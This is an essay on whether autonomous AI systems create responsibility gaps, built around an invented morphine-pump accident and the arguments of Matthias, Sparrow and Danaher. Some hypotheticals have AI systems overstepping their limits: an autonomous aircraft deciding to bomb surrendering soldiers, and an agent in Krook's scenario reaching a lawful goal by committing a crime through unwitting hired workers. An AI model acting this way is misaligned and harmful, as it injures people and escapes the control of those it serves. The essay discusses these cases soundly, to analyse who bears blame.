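# Responsibility gaps in autonomous AI systems: are they real, and can they be closed?

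## What a responsibility gap is

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for blame. Philosophers apply the term mainly to autonomous systems, which are machines that choose and carry out actions without a human deciding each one, such as self-driving cars and some weapons. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and other writers have applied it to companies and states. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, partly because "responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

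An invented case helps distinguish the meanings. After an operation, a hospital gives a woman morphine through an infusion pump. A nurse would key in the rate on an older pump, but this one reads the patient's pulse, breathing rate and movements and sets the dose itself, using software that the manufacturer trained on earlier patients' records. During the night her breathing turns shallow, her blood oxygen falls and she grows restless. The software treats restlessness as a sign of pain, so the pump raises the dose, which weakens her breathing further. By the time the nurse checks on her, she has permanent brain damage.

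### Five senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility means having played a part in bringing something about. The pump, the nurse who connected it, the doctor who ordered it and the engineers who wrote its software all have it. Saying so does not criticize any of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly has got into her eye. She causes her colleagues' deaths, but only in the way a loose stair causes a fall.

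Blameworthiness is backward-looking moral responsibility, which means deserving blame for something that has happened. If the nurse had silenced the pump's alarm because the noise annoyed her, she would deserve blame for what followed, even if no one ever reproached her. The pump itself is a poor candidate for blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "moral incapacity" for AI systems, which have no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions, and denies that better engineering would change this. The Cambridge chapter is more cautious about future machines but agrees that present ones are poor candidates, since blame has no point when nothing can affect its target. The dispute about responsibility gaps is therefore mostly about the people around the machine.

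Role responsibility consists of the duties a person has because of their position. The nurse must check on her patients, and the engineers must test their software before a hospital relies on it. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the story of a sea captain to distinguish role responsibility from causal responsibility. The captain's role made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, but he got drunk every night and was causally responsible for the loss of the ship.

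A person can also have duties without holding any post. A visitor who sees that the patient has stopped breathing ought to call for help. This is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to make sure that something goes well or is put right, whether or not one is to blame. After the accident, the hospital has such a duty to treat the patient, tell her family the truth and take the other pumps off the wards, and it would have that duty even if it had done nothing wrong.

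Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. It often accompanies blame but can exist without it. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so if it applied to the pump's manufacturer, the patient could claim compensation without showing that any engineer had been careless. Some criminal offences also require no proof of fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) cites an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled waters. A court can convict someone of it even if they could not reasonably have known about the pollution. The article calls such convictions unjust because they condemn a person as a wrongdoer. An order to pay compensation need not condemn anyone, so lawmakers can impose one more freely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that regulators can hold firms responsible for what their systems do despite the loss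 of human knowledge and control.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blameworthiness. The control condition requires that a person was able to influence what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates these with two cases in which a guest causes a Ming vase to break but is not to blame. In the first, a running child knocks the guest into the vase, so she has no control over breaking it. In the second, the guest opens a door onto the vase just after someone has put it there, so she could not have known it was there.

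Other lists of the conditions for responsibility are a little longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds that the person must have acted freely. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They also distinguish three ways a person can escape blame for something that would normally deserve it. On the hospital ward, a nurse who left the pump unwatched to restart another patient's heart has a justification, because she did the right thing. A doctor who relied on test results that the manufacturer had secretly falsified has an excuse. A four-year-old visitor who pressed the pump's buttons is exempt, because he is not yet a moral agent.

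The words "should have known" cover negligence. Suppose an engineer never tested the software on restless patients, and so did not know that it would mistake lack of oxygen for pain. If a competent engineer would have run that test, she meets the knowledge condition despite her ignorance, because she should have known. According to Greenberg in *What Does It Say About Me?*, Hart's account of negligence rests on the commonplace idea that responsibility requires the capacity to have done otherwise. The engineer had that capacity, since she could have run the test.

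The "strong internalists" described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reject this. They hold that people are to blame only if the blame traces back to a moment when they knowingly acted wrongly. On this view, an engineer who never thought of the missing test is not to blame unless she had earlier knowingly neglected to learn her job. The same is true of most careless drivers, parents and surgeons, and strong internalists accept that people should give up much of their ordinary blaming. If they are right, harms for which no one is to blame are very common, and machines have little to do with it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue more generally that debates about responsibility gaps correspond to old debates in the theory of responsibility.

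A narrower disagreement, about how precisely a person must have been able to foresee the harm, matters more for autonomous systems. Everyone who dealt with the pump knew that a pump can give a patient too much morphine, but no one foresaw this particular spiral of shallow breathing, restlessness and rising doses. Some philosophers require that the specific consequence was foreseeable, and others only that its general type was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the second view may be more intuitive, since a teacher who skips her preparation is to blame for misleading the class even if she could not have guessed which question she would answer wrongly. But it also raises the question of how broad the type may be. If it were enough to foresee that something bad might happen, hardly anyone who used a machine could plead ignorance.

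### The definition

Now suppose everyone did their work well. The engineers ran every test that competent engineers run, but none of those tests covered the flaw. The doctor chose the pump for a suitable patient. The nurse made her rounds on time, and the damage happened between two rounds. None of them could have known what the pump would do that night, and none was in a position to stop it. Yet if a nurse had repeatedly raised the dose by hand while the patient's breathing failed, the family would rightly have blamed her.

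A responsibility gap exists when a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for being to blame. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* similarly describes a gap as a harm for which no one satisfies the control and knowledge conditions, but argues that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use a stronger definition, in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame *is* fitting although no human can bear it. They conclude that the concept is incoherent, and it is hard to call blame fitting when it fits nobody. The weaker word "seems" avoids this problem and leaves open whether blame is called for.

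Wanting someone to blame is not enough to make blame seem called for. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field, Da Silva (2024) points out that the owner of a house destroyed by a storm may want someone to blame, but that all sides agree she would be unreasonable to expect to find someone. He reports a three-part test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that distinguishes the pump from the storm: a "merely minimal agent" did the thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A minimal agent acts on its own but cannot weigh moral reasons, which arguably describes the pump but does not describe a storm.

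The result of the comparison with a human depends a lot on how one describes the imaginary nurse. If a skilled nurse who had only the pulse, breathing rate and movements to go on would have made the same mistake, she would not have been to blame either, and there would be no gap by this test. But two people who agree on every fact about the pump may describe the nurse differently.

### Four cases that look like gaps

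In a pure accident, no one is to blame and nothing calls for blame. For example, a valve in an old-fashioned pump might crack because of a flaw in the metal that no inspection could have found. The patient's injury is just as bad, but her family has suffered a misfortune, not a wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that some supposed gaps are pure accidents.

In a responsibility gap, no one is blameworthy, which is different from a case where someone is to blame but no one can find out who. For example, someone on the ward switched off the pump's alarm, but the log does not record the name. The Cambridge chapter compares this second case to stepping in chewing gum dropped by someone who deserves a reprimand but is long gone. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and poor records or opaque software make them harder to tell apart.

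Blame may also be spread thinly over many people, which is called the problem of many hands. A real case similar to the invented pump is Therac-25, a computer-controlled but not autonomous radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any single person, but that does not mean nobody was to blame.

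Writers disagree about how to classify such cases. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. The Cambridge chapter holds that several people were morally responsible and that the only difficulty is working out how responsible each one was. Da Silva presents the disaster as a leading example of a gap, because for him a gap is any mismatch between the blame people deserve and the blame the harm seems to demand. When people are blameworthy but their blame adds up to less than the harm seems to demand, it is clearer to call the shortfall a responsibility deficit. A responsibility gap in the strict sense requires that nobody did anything blameworthy, so if five employees each made a small slip with the pump, there is a deficit rather than a gap.

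In the last of these cases, a manager at the manufacturer saw the dangerous test results, hid them and died before the accident. He deserved blame, but no one can now make him answer for it. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* defines a responsibility gap as a case like this, in which someone is responsible but cannot be held to account. This is a failure of enforcement, and better enforcement could fix it, but it would not help in cases where everyone is innocent.

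### Four gaps or one?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual debate treats several problems with different causes as one. Their "culpability gap" is the responsibility gap as defined above. People who contribute to a harm more often have a legitimate excuse when a complex machine is involved, because more parties take part in running it, its behaviour may change with new data, and even its designers may not understand its reasoning. They think bureaucracies and corporations can produce the same gap without learning software. They worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that angry people with no proper target will look for a scapegoat.

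The moral accountability gap, as they call it, concerns explanations between people. The patient's husband asks the doctor why the pump kept raising the dose, and she cannot tell him because she cannot follow how the software reached that decision. He may not be accusing her of anything. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls the duty to give such an explanation answerability and puts it before blame. For example, a driver who has hit a parked car owes the owner an explanation, and a good one clears her of blame.

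A public accountability gap arises when public officials have a duty to explain and fail to meet it. Suppose the hospital belongs to the state and a parliamentary committee asks why the health ministry chose this pump. To answer, the ministry may depend on a manufacturer that keeps its software secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have shifted discretion in public agencies from the officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts. Some of these work for private contractors, and outsiders rarely see what any of them do.

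The active responsibility gap is forward-looking. People who design or use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may realise it but lack the skill or will to act. One of the pump's engineers believes her job ends once the pump controls pain well on average. A nurse knows she should override a bad dose, but no one has taught her how, and her manager dislikes overrides.

Da Silva rightly objects that using one name for all these problems invites confusion, since solving the other three could leave the culpability gap unchanged. A pump that displayed a reason for every dose would help the doctor answer the husband, but there might still be no one to blame. The problems do affect one another, however. If the engineer should have recognised her duty but didn't, she was negligent, so the active responsibility gap has led to someone being to blame. And a husband who gets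 no explanation cannot tell whether no one is to blame or the culprit has not been found.

### Possibility, occurrence and repair

The definition leaves open whether a responsibility gap is possible, whether one has ever occurred, and whether the proposed ways of closing gaps provide for blame or only for payment and repair.

Philosophical argument bears on whether responsibility gaps are possible. Anyone who offers the pump case as an example of a gap must defend each of its assumptions, above all that there was no one who should have known of the danger. Accident reports cannot settle the question, because finding a culprit in one case does not show that there will be one in every case.

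Whether a gap has occurred depends on what particular people knew, when they could have stepped in, and what a competent person in the same post would have done. Accident investigations are the best source for these facts, although a list of causes does not by itself establish who is to blame. Experiments on how people assign blame bear on the other half of the definition, whether blame seems called for. They can show which harms people think call for blame and whom they blame, but not who deserves it.

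To find out who must pay, we can look at the decisions of courts and legislatures, which determine who must compensate a victim and on what grounds. Whether those decisions make anyone blameworthy is a matter for argument. Da Silva notes that a person whom the law makes liable may not be genuinely responsible for the harm, in which case the gap remains. If a court orders the pump's manufacturer to compensate the patient under strict liability, she will have money for her care, but there may still be no one who deserves blame for her injury.

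## The argument that autonomy leaves no one to blame

The pump case might be a freak accident in which several careful people missed the same flaw. Three philosophers have argued that such cases will become more common as machines become more autonomous. Andreas Matthias made the argument about machines that learn, Robert Sparrow about weapons, and John Danaher about robots in everyday life.

### Matthias on machines that learn

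Matthias's *The responsibility gap* begins with the ordinary rule that responsibility for a machine depends on control over it. A manufacturer's manual tells the operator what the machine will do in normal use. Because she can predict and direct it, she is responsible for the results. If the machine does something outside its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. The same rule applies to a candle, even though it needs no printed manual. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

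Matthias thinks that learning machines break this link. His argument has six steps, some of which he leaves unstated:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. When a machine learns from experience, its manufacturer and operator can no longer predict or control everything it does.
3. They therefore do not deserve blame for harm that results from what it has learned.
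4. The machine does not deserve blame either.
5. No one else had more control than the manufacturer and the operator.
6. Some harms therefore leave no one to blame.

Most of the paper defends step 2. Matthias hardly argues for step 4. He declines to discuss whether machines are really intelligent, and says that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Sparrow and Danaher later argued for step 4.

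His first example is a vehicle on Mars that an operator steers from Earth. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to judge similar-looking ground ahead. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that her method was sound and that the vehicle acted on records it made after reaching Mars.

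Matthias then considers more familiar machines. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. A program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer misdiagnoses a healthy patient with the disease. An advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

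These examples support the argument to different degrees. The loss of the Mars vehicle wrongs no one, so blame hardly seems warranted. The makers of the cancer program knew that it would raise false alarms, and chose to accept them because missed cancers are worse. Matthias says that society takes on this risk for the sake of the benefits, but in that case someone knowingly made a decision that they can defend or regret. The robot dog comes closest to a responsibility gap, because it hurts a child through behaviour that nobody programmed, and a person who charged through a flat in the same way would deserve blame.

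### How programmers lose control

Matthias traces programmers' gradual loss of control through the methods they use. In conventional software, the programmer writes every instruction. Anyone can read the program and find the faulty line, so an error is her error. She gives up a little control when she writes an expert system, which is a collection of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions. She may not know in what order the computer will apply the rules, but she can still read and correct each one.

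A neural network has no such list of rules. It learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. Nobody can tell what it has learned by reading the weights, so engineers have to infer it from test cases. The invented pump is a system of this kind, which is why careful testing could miss its flaw.

The pump might also keep learning on the ward. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and keeps those that work well, often continues while the system is in use. Matthias's example is a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the lifts should learn to wait there, and when it ends they should learn to stop waiting there. A test result from last month may no longer describe such a system. Because the system learns partly by making mistakes, its creator cannot remove every error without preventing it from learning.

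Programmers have less control over evolved code. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate solutions, discards the worst and recombines the rest. To find a way through a maze, for example, it might evolve strings of "left" and "right". The programmer still decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, however, the computer evolves whole programs, so a layer of machine-written code separates the programmer from the product. A mobile agent, whether a robot or a program that roams the internet, acts out of its creator's sight, so she may learn of a fault too late to step in.

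Matthias concludes that the programmer has turned from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms", and that the machine's surroundings gain the influence she loses. He doubts that human supervisors can make up for her lost influence, because some machines have better information than the people watching them and others act too fast to supervise. He also thinks that society will not give up such machines, so it has to live with the gap or find a new way to deal with it.

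His survey mixes losses of knowledge with losses of control. An engineer who cannot read a network's weights may still be able to switch it off, and the creator of a roaming program may understand it perfectly but be unable to reach it. These losses are also only partial, because engineers still choose the training examples, the tests, and where the machine may operate.

Matthias considers, in two footnotes, how the makers might remain responsible. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. He also admits that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but replies that knowing that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance still gives them no guarantee against errors. He is right about that, but people often deserve blame for taking risks whose outcome they could not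 have predicted exactly. Much of the opposition to Matthias starts from this objection.

### Sparrow on killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-piloted aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. In his scenario, there is no malfunction or mistaken identity, and the machine understands the situation and has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

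Sparrow draws a conclusion about what armies may do:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its designers are not responsible for what it chooses to do, unless they were negligent.
3. The officer who sent it into battle is not responsible for its choices either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
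5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

He clears the designers for two reasons. They may have warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

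It is harder to show that the commanding officer is not responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow says that armed forces prefer to treat autonomous weapons in the same way, and he accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He rejects it for more autonomous weapons because they pick their own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it. Their autonomy is not a form of inaccuracy, and armies hope they will hit the right targets more reliably than shells do. At some point, Sparrow argues, it becomes unfair to blame the officer. He does not say where that point lies, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" have chosen otherwise remains somewhat mysterious.

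He compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the commander does not control, but is too young to understand their moral significance. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, so the problem is not unreliability. He suggests that children and some future machines have enough autonomy that the adults who deploy them cannot be blamed for what they do, but too little to be blamed themselves.

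The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply to Sparrow, since most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle, and more severely than one who sends adults. Sparrow can answer that the commander is to blame for using children, not for each killing they then choose to carry out. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman calls the remaining blame the "soldier's share", meaning the part that would fall on a human soldier who had done the killing.

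Sparrow's reasoning depends on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, for ends of its own, no one else is responsible for what it does. Schieman objects that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. He cites Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman thinks Green's superiors share the blame because they kept him on duty, and that this does not reduce Green's own guilt. The case is a good counterexample to the principle as Sparrow states it, but it does not show that superiors would be to blame for what a weapon did if it had given no warning signs.

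Sparrow says that keeping a human in charge of every decision to fire would avoid the problem, but only for a while. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Even a pilot who pulls the trigger himself may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. If the identification is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

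### Danaher on the wish for a culprit

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) moved the argument from war to everyday robots, such as self-driving cars. He thinks lawmakers can solve compensation fairly easily, through strict liability or public insurance funds, but that punishment is more difficult. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more tasks, so people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But often neither will be a fitting target. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap.

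He supports the psychological part with evidence about how people blame and punish. People tend to see intention behind events even where there is none. In experiments, they punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. They also tend to match a punishment to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender is, rather than to how well it would deter others.

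Danaher's claim that no one is a fitting target for retribution adapts the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow, so his case is not independent of theirs. If a robot's makers do deserve severe blame, retribution has a fitting target. Danaher also holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. An engineer who caused the pump accident by carelessly skipping a test would not meet that standard. She would still deserve some blame, so there could be a retribution gap without a responsibility gap. Danaher adds that because large teams build sophisticated robots, each member may deserve only a small share of the blame, which would be a responsibility deficit.

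Danaher's argument assumes less than the others in one respect, since it requires only that people want to blame someone, not that blame is warranted. Someone who believes in retribution might object that if no one deserves punishment, no one is escaping deserved punishment, and nothing has gone wrong. Danaher accepts this but still expects trouble. Angry people may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that cannot name a culprit and take the law into their own hands. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want less retribution in criminal justice, since they could offer something else to fill the gap.

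One way to ensure that someone is to blame would be to treat the managers of robotics companies like military commanders and hold them responsible for whatever their robots do. Danaher thinks this might work, but such a rule can punish someone who does not deserve it. He recalls the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed after the Second World War for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing.

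### Could a machine bear the blame?

All three arguments fail if the machine itself can be to blame. Sparrow argues that it can't, because a responsible agent must be a fit target for punishment, and punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people took seriously. If they punished it for a bombing and later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would have to feel that they had gravely wronged the robot. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever reach this stage. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them into battle would no longer spare an army the loss of its soldiers.

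The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, to the contrary, that some future military robots could themselves deserve blame. According to the essay, a robot that works among people must be able to learn from moral criticism, because fixed rules cannot cover everything people do. It would need "machine guilt", a state that represents an act as wrong, registers how serious the wrong was, and changes how the robot acts in future. When people blame someone, they mark an act as wrong and ask the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. The essay argues that a robot with machine guilt could respond in the right way and would therefore deserve blame within its field of operation. On this account, the robot would not need the capacity to feel pain, and an army could deploy it without endangering a being that has moral claims of its own. The essay offers this as an answer to Sparrow's worry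 about losing soldiers.

An obvious objection is that punishment would mean nothing to such a robot. The essay concedes that treatment which does no harm may not strictly count as punishment, but argues that the pain of punishment is useful mainly because it teaches people to behave better, and a robot could learn that without pain. If victims would still feel cheated because the robot did not suffer, the essay suggests they may want cruelty for its own sake.

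This reply is a large concession. According to the essay itself, engineers could design the robot to correct itself, without punishment, as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. If telling the robot is enough, it is hard to see what condemning it adds. For the families of the dead soldiers, the outcome would resemble a product recall more than a conviction. Whether the robot *deserves* blame then depends on whether blame is mainly a way of changing behaviour, which is disputed. People who think blame also expresses what a wrongdoer deserves will not consider a machine that feels nothing a suitable target.

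Current systems already show part of the behaviour the essay describes. A chatbot will usually apologise when a user criticises it, but the apology need not change what it does in the next conversation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires, because they cannot commit themselves to anything as authors of their own statements. People can judge a model's answer to be wrong, even morally wrong, without the model being responsible for it.

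Whether the law should treat an AI system as a person is a separate question. Companies are legal persons that can own property and owe damages, and lawmakers gave them this status without first deciding whether a company has a conscience. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that states may need ways to hold an AI agent itself accountable when it has no identifiable owner and might run for a long time without human oversight. Authorities could then act against the agent, but this would not make it blameworthy.

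Pope Leo XIV opposes legal personhood for AI. On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. AFP (2026) reported his view that the people who develop AI agents should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. In May he had written that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences" (TheWrap, 2026).

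His October warning is about the effects of a legal rule, and it is worth taking seriously. Danaher points out that a company might profit from making its robots humanlike and secretive if people then blamed the robots instead of the company. Legal personhood for robots could protect companies in a similar way. But the warning is not an answer to Matthias's argument, because making developers liable for a harm does not make them blameworthy for it.

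### Does a gap make a weapon wrong to use?

Sparrow's conclusion also depends on the premise that war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He defends the premise mainly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people when no one can be responsible treats them like vermin, and their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without culprits, and armies that do not fear prosecution are likely to fight more brutally.

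He allows for exceptions, since some deaths in war are accidents and no one's fault. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them. This qualification makes the premise more plausible but the argument harder to complete, because deaths with no one to blame would have to be normal for an autonomous weapon, not just possible. If most of its wrongful killings resulted from poor testing or reckless orders, the premise would not rule it out.

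The Gradient's essay discusses two replies by other philosophers. In one, Stephen Kershnar points out that a dying man may use force to defend others even though he will not live to answer for his mistakes. The essay responds that a dead man can still deserve blame, whereas Sparrow worries about cases where nobody does. This seems right, because Kershnar's example is about whether blame can be enforced.

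Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers may properly build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years. If heavier rain brings it down, people may die without anyone being to blame, but building the bridge was not wrong. Simpson and Müller conclude that an army may use autonomous weapons if they endanger civilians less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows.

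The essay answers that the comparison proves too much. If an army trained its soldiers so well that they met both conditions, and one of them then committed a war crime, everyone would still ask whether she deserved punishment. But the soldier, unlike the bridge, can deserve blame. If an autonomous weapon can too, as the essay claims, there is no gap to object to. If it cannot, the bridge seems the better comparison, and a gap alone does not make the weapon wrong to use.

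Sparrow later relied less on the argument from responsibility. In *Robots and Respect*, he grants that it probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than some weapons in development would have. Those weapons may have no agency and simply carry out the intentions of the officers who use them. He also accepts that robots may be able to tell military from civilian targets reliably in limited settings, such as combat against submarines. He still supports a ban, because he thinks sending a machine to kill people expresses disrespect for them. This objection could hold even if an officer were fully to blame for every wrongful death. Sparrow argues that what counts as disrespect depends partly on shared social attitudes, as it does in the treatment of corpses, and surveys show strong public hostility to robots that kill.

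### A strong claim and a weak one

These arguments support claims of different strengths. The strong claim is that autonomous systems can cause harms for which no one is to blame, even in principle. The weak claim is that autonomy makes blame harder to place, because more people contributed to the harm, the evidence is harder to interpret, or each person's share is smaller. Better records and clearer duties might solve the second problem, but if the strong claim is true, there will still be cases where no one is to blame even when the record is complete.

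Matthias and Sparrow make the strong claim that autonomy leaves no one to blame. Matthias makes it about learning machines, which he says their makers are "in principle" unable to predict. Sparrow makes it about weapons more autonomous than those of 2007. Danaher calls his claim modest. He thinks blaming robots or their makers will sometimes be right but will become difficult as robots gain autonomy.

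*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) comes close to making the strong claim about today's AI agents, which are programs that can make purchases or send messages with little supervision. Krook imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. It hires people online to do the physical work, and none of them knows what the work is for. Agents can already post jobs on a website called RentAHuman, where one advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. An agent could in the same way hire one person to copy a key and another to collect a parcel. The agent cannot have criminal intent in law, the workers may have none, and Krook argues that neither the developer nor the user could predict what the agent would do. The agent might therefore commit a crime "that no one is responsible for".

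Krook's conclusion is limited to criminal law. A user who lacks criminal intent may still have been careless, and so deserve moral blame. Krook also lists ways an agent can depart from its instructions, including errors, poor alignment with what the user wants, and hidden commands planted by outsiders. Since these problems are known, a developer or user who ignored them could not easily plead ignorance. He proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. People who take such risks should usually have known about them, so they may meet the knowledge condition after all.

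Other recent papers make weaker claims. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), about people who seek personal advice from chatbots, says that no single human fully controls what a chatbot tells a particular user. But a person can be to blame without having full control, and several people can share the blame. The paper also describes companies that advertise their products in medical-sounding terms and then rely on disclaimers when someone is harmed, which is a reason to blame the companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force, and that their owners may be impossible to find, though such owners may still deserve blame. To establish the strong claim for present agents, someone would have to describe a harm that no one who built, sold or used the agent should have foreseen or could have prevented.

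## Tracing blame to earlier choices, commands and professional roles

Matthias and Sparrow look for a culprit at the moment the machine acts. By then its makers are far away, and its operator may be unable to stop it. Many critics reply that whoever made the earlier choice that put the machine there can deserve the blame.

### The drunk driver

In what philosophers call tracing, a person who could not control a harm when it happened is to blame for it because of an earlier faulty choice. For example, a man drinks all evening in a bar, drives off and runs over a pedestrian. He is too drunk to brake in time, so he does not meet the control condition. He is still to blame, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew that he would drive home.

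A drunk driver both makes the bad choice and causes the crash, whereas with an autonomous machine, a person makes the choice and the machine does the damage. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that tracing still works. Someone who sabotages another person's car may well be to blame for the accident that follows, even though he wasn't driving. They give the example of an industrial plant where a machine breaks down and injures a worker after the safety officers and managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, but the officers and managers do not. A self-driving car has no human operator, but if its engineers were negligent, they are to blame for a crash in the same indirect way.

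An obvious place to look for a faulty choice is the decision to deploy a machine, which involves several smaller decisions. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), organisations decide whether to use a system, how much authority to give it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. The hospital in the pump case could have bought the pump but required a nurse to approve every dose increase. A paper from HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, applies similar reasoning to weapons. It argues that unpredictability does not remove moral responsibility, because the politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that the results would be unpredictable and might include massive loss of life.

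*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replaces the drunk driver with a driver with epilepsy, who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He did not know he would have a seizure on that trip, but he knew he might, and he drove anyway. According to the chapter, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car are in the same position. They cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, such as the weapon killing civilians or the car hitting a cyclist.

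This comparison is weaker than the one with the drunk driver, who had already done something wrong before he hit anyone. If the driver with epilepsy had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, few people would blame him for the cyclist's injuries. According to the chapter, people who take a risk accept responsibility for it, but a parent who drives a child to school takes a risk too. We can trace blame to an earlier choice only if that choice was a bad one.

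### Foreseeing harm without predicting the error

Matthias might answer that no one could have known the choice was bad, because no one could predict what the machine would do. This answer overlooks that people can estimate how many errors a machine will make without knowing when it will make them. Suppose a group of hospitals plans to let its pumps make 50,000 dosing decisions next year, and good tests have shown that the pumps make a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions. Nobody can say which decisions will be wrong, and a doctor who predicts that the next dose will be safe has a 99.99 percent chance of being right. But the hospitals can expect about five dangerous errors over the year.

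Over the whole year, however, the expected number of errors is 50,000 × 1/10,000, which is five. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of getting through the year without any is

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 percent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 99.3 percent. The managers who approve the plan do not know which patients will be in danger, or when. But they cannot say afterwards that they had no idea it might happen. Matthias objected that statistics give no guarantee against errors, but here they come close to guaranteeing one.

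The assumption of independence affects the result less than one might expect. If a shared fault makes the errors come in bursts of five, the hospitals should expect one burst a year, and the chance of at least one error in a year falls to about 63 percent, which is still far too high for anyone to claim to be surprised.

The people who can best foresee the harm may be those furthest from the patient. On these figures, a nurse who oversees 20 of the 50,000 decisions has only about a 1 in 500 chance of encountering an error, but the managers who chose the pump for every ward can be almost certain that one will occur.

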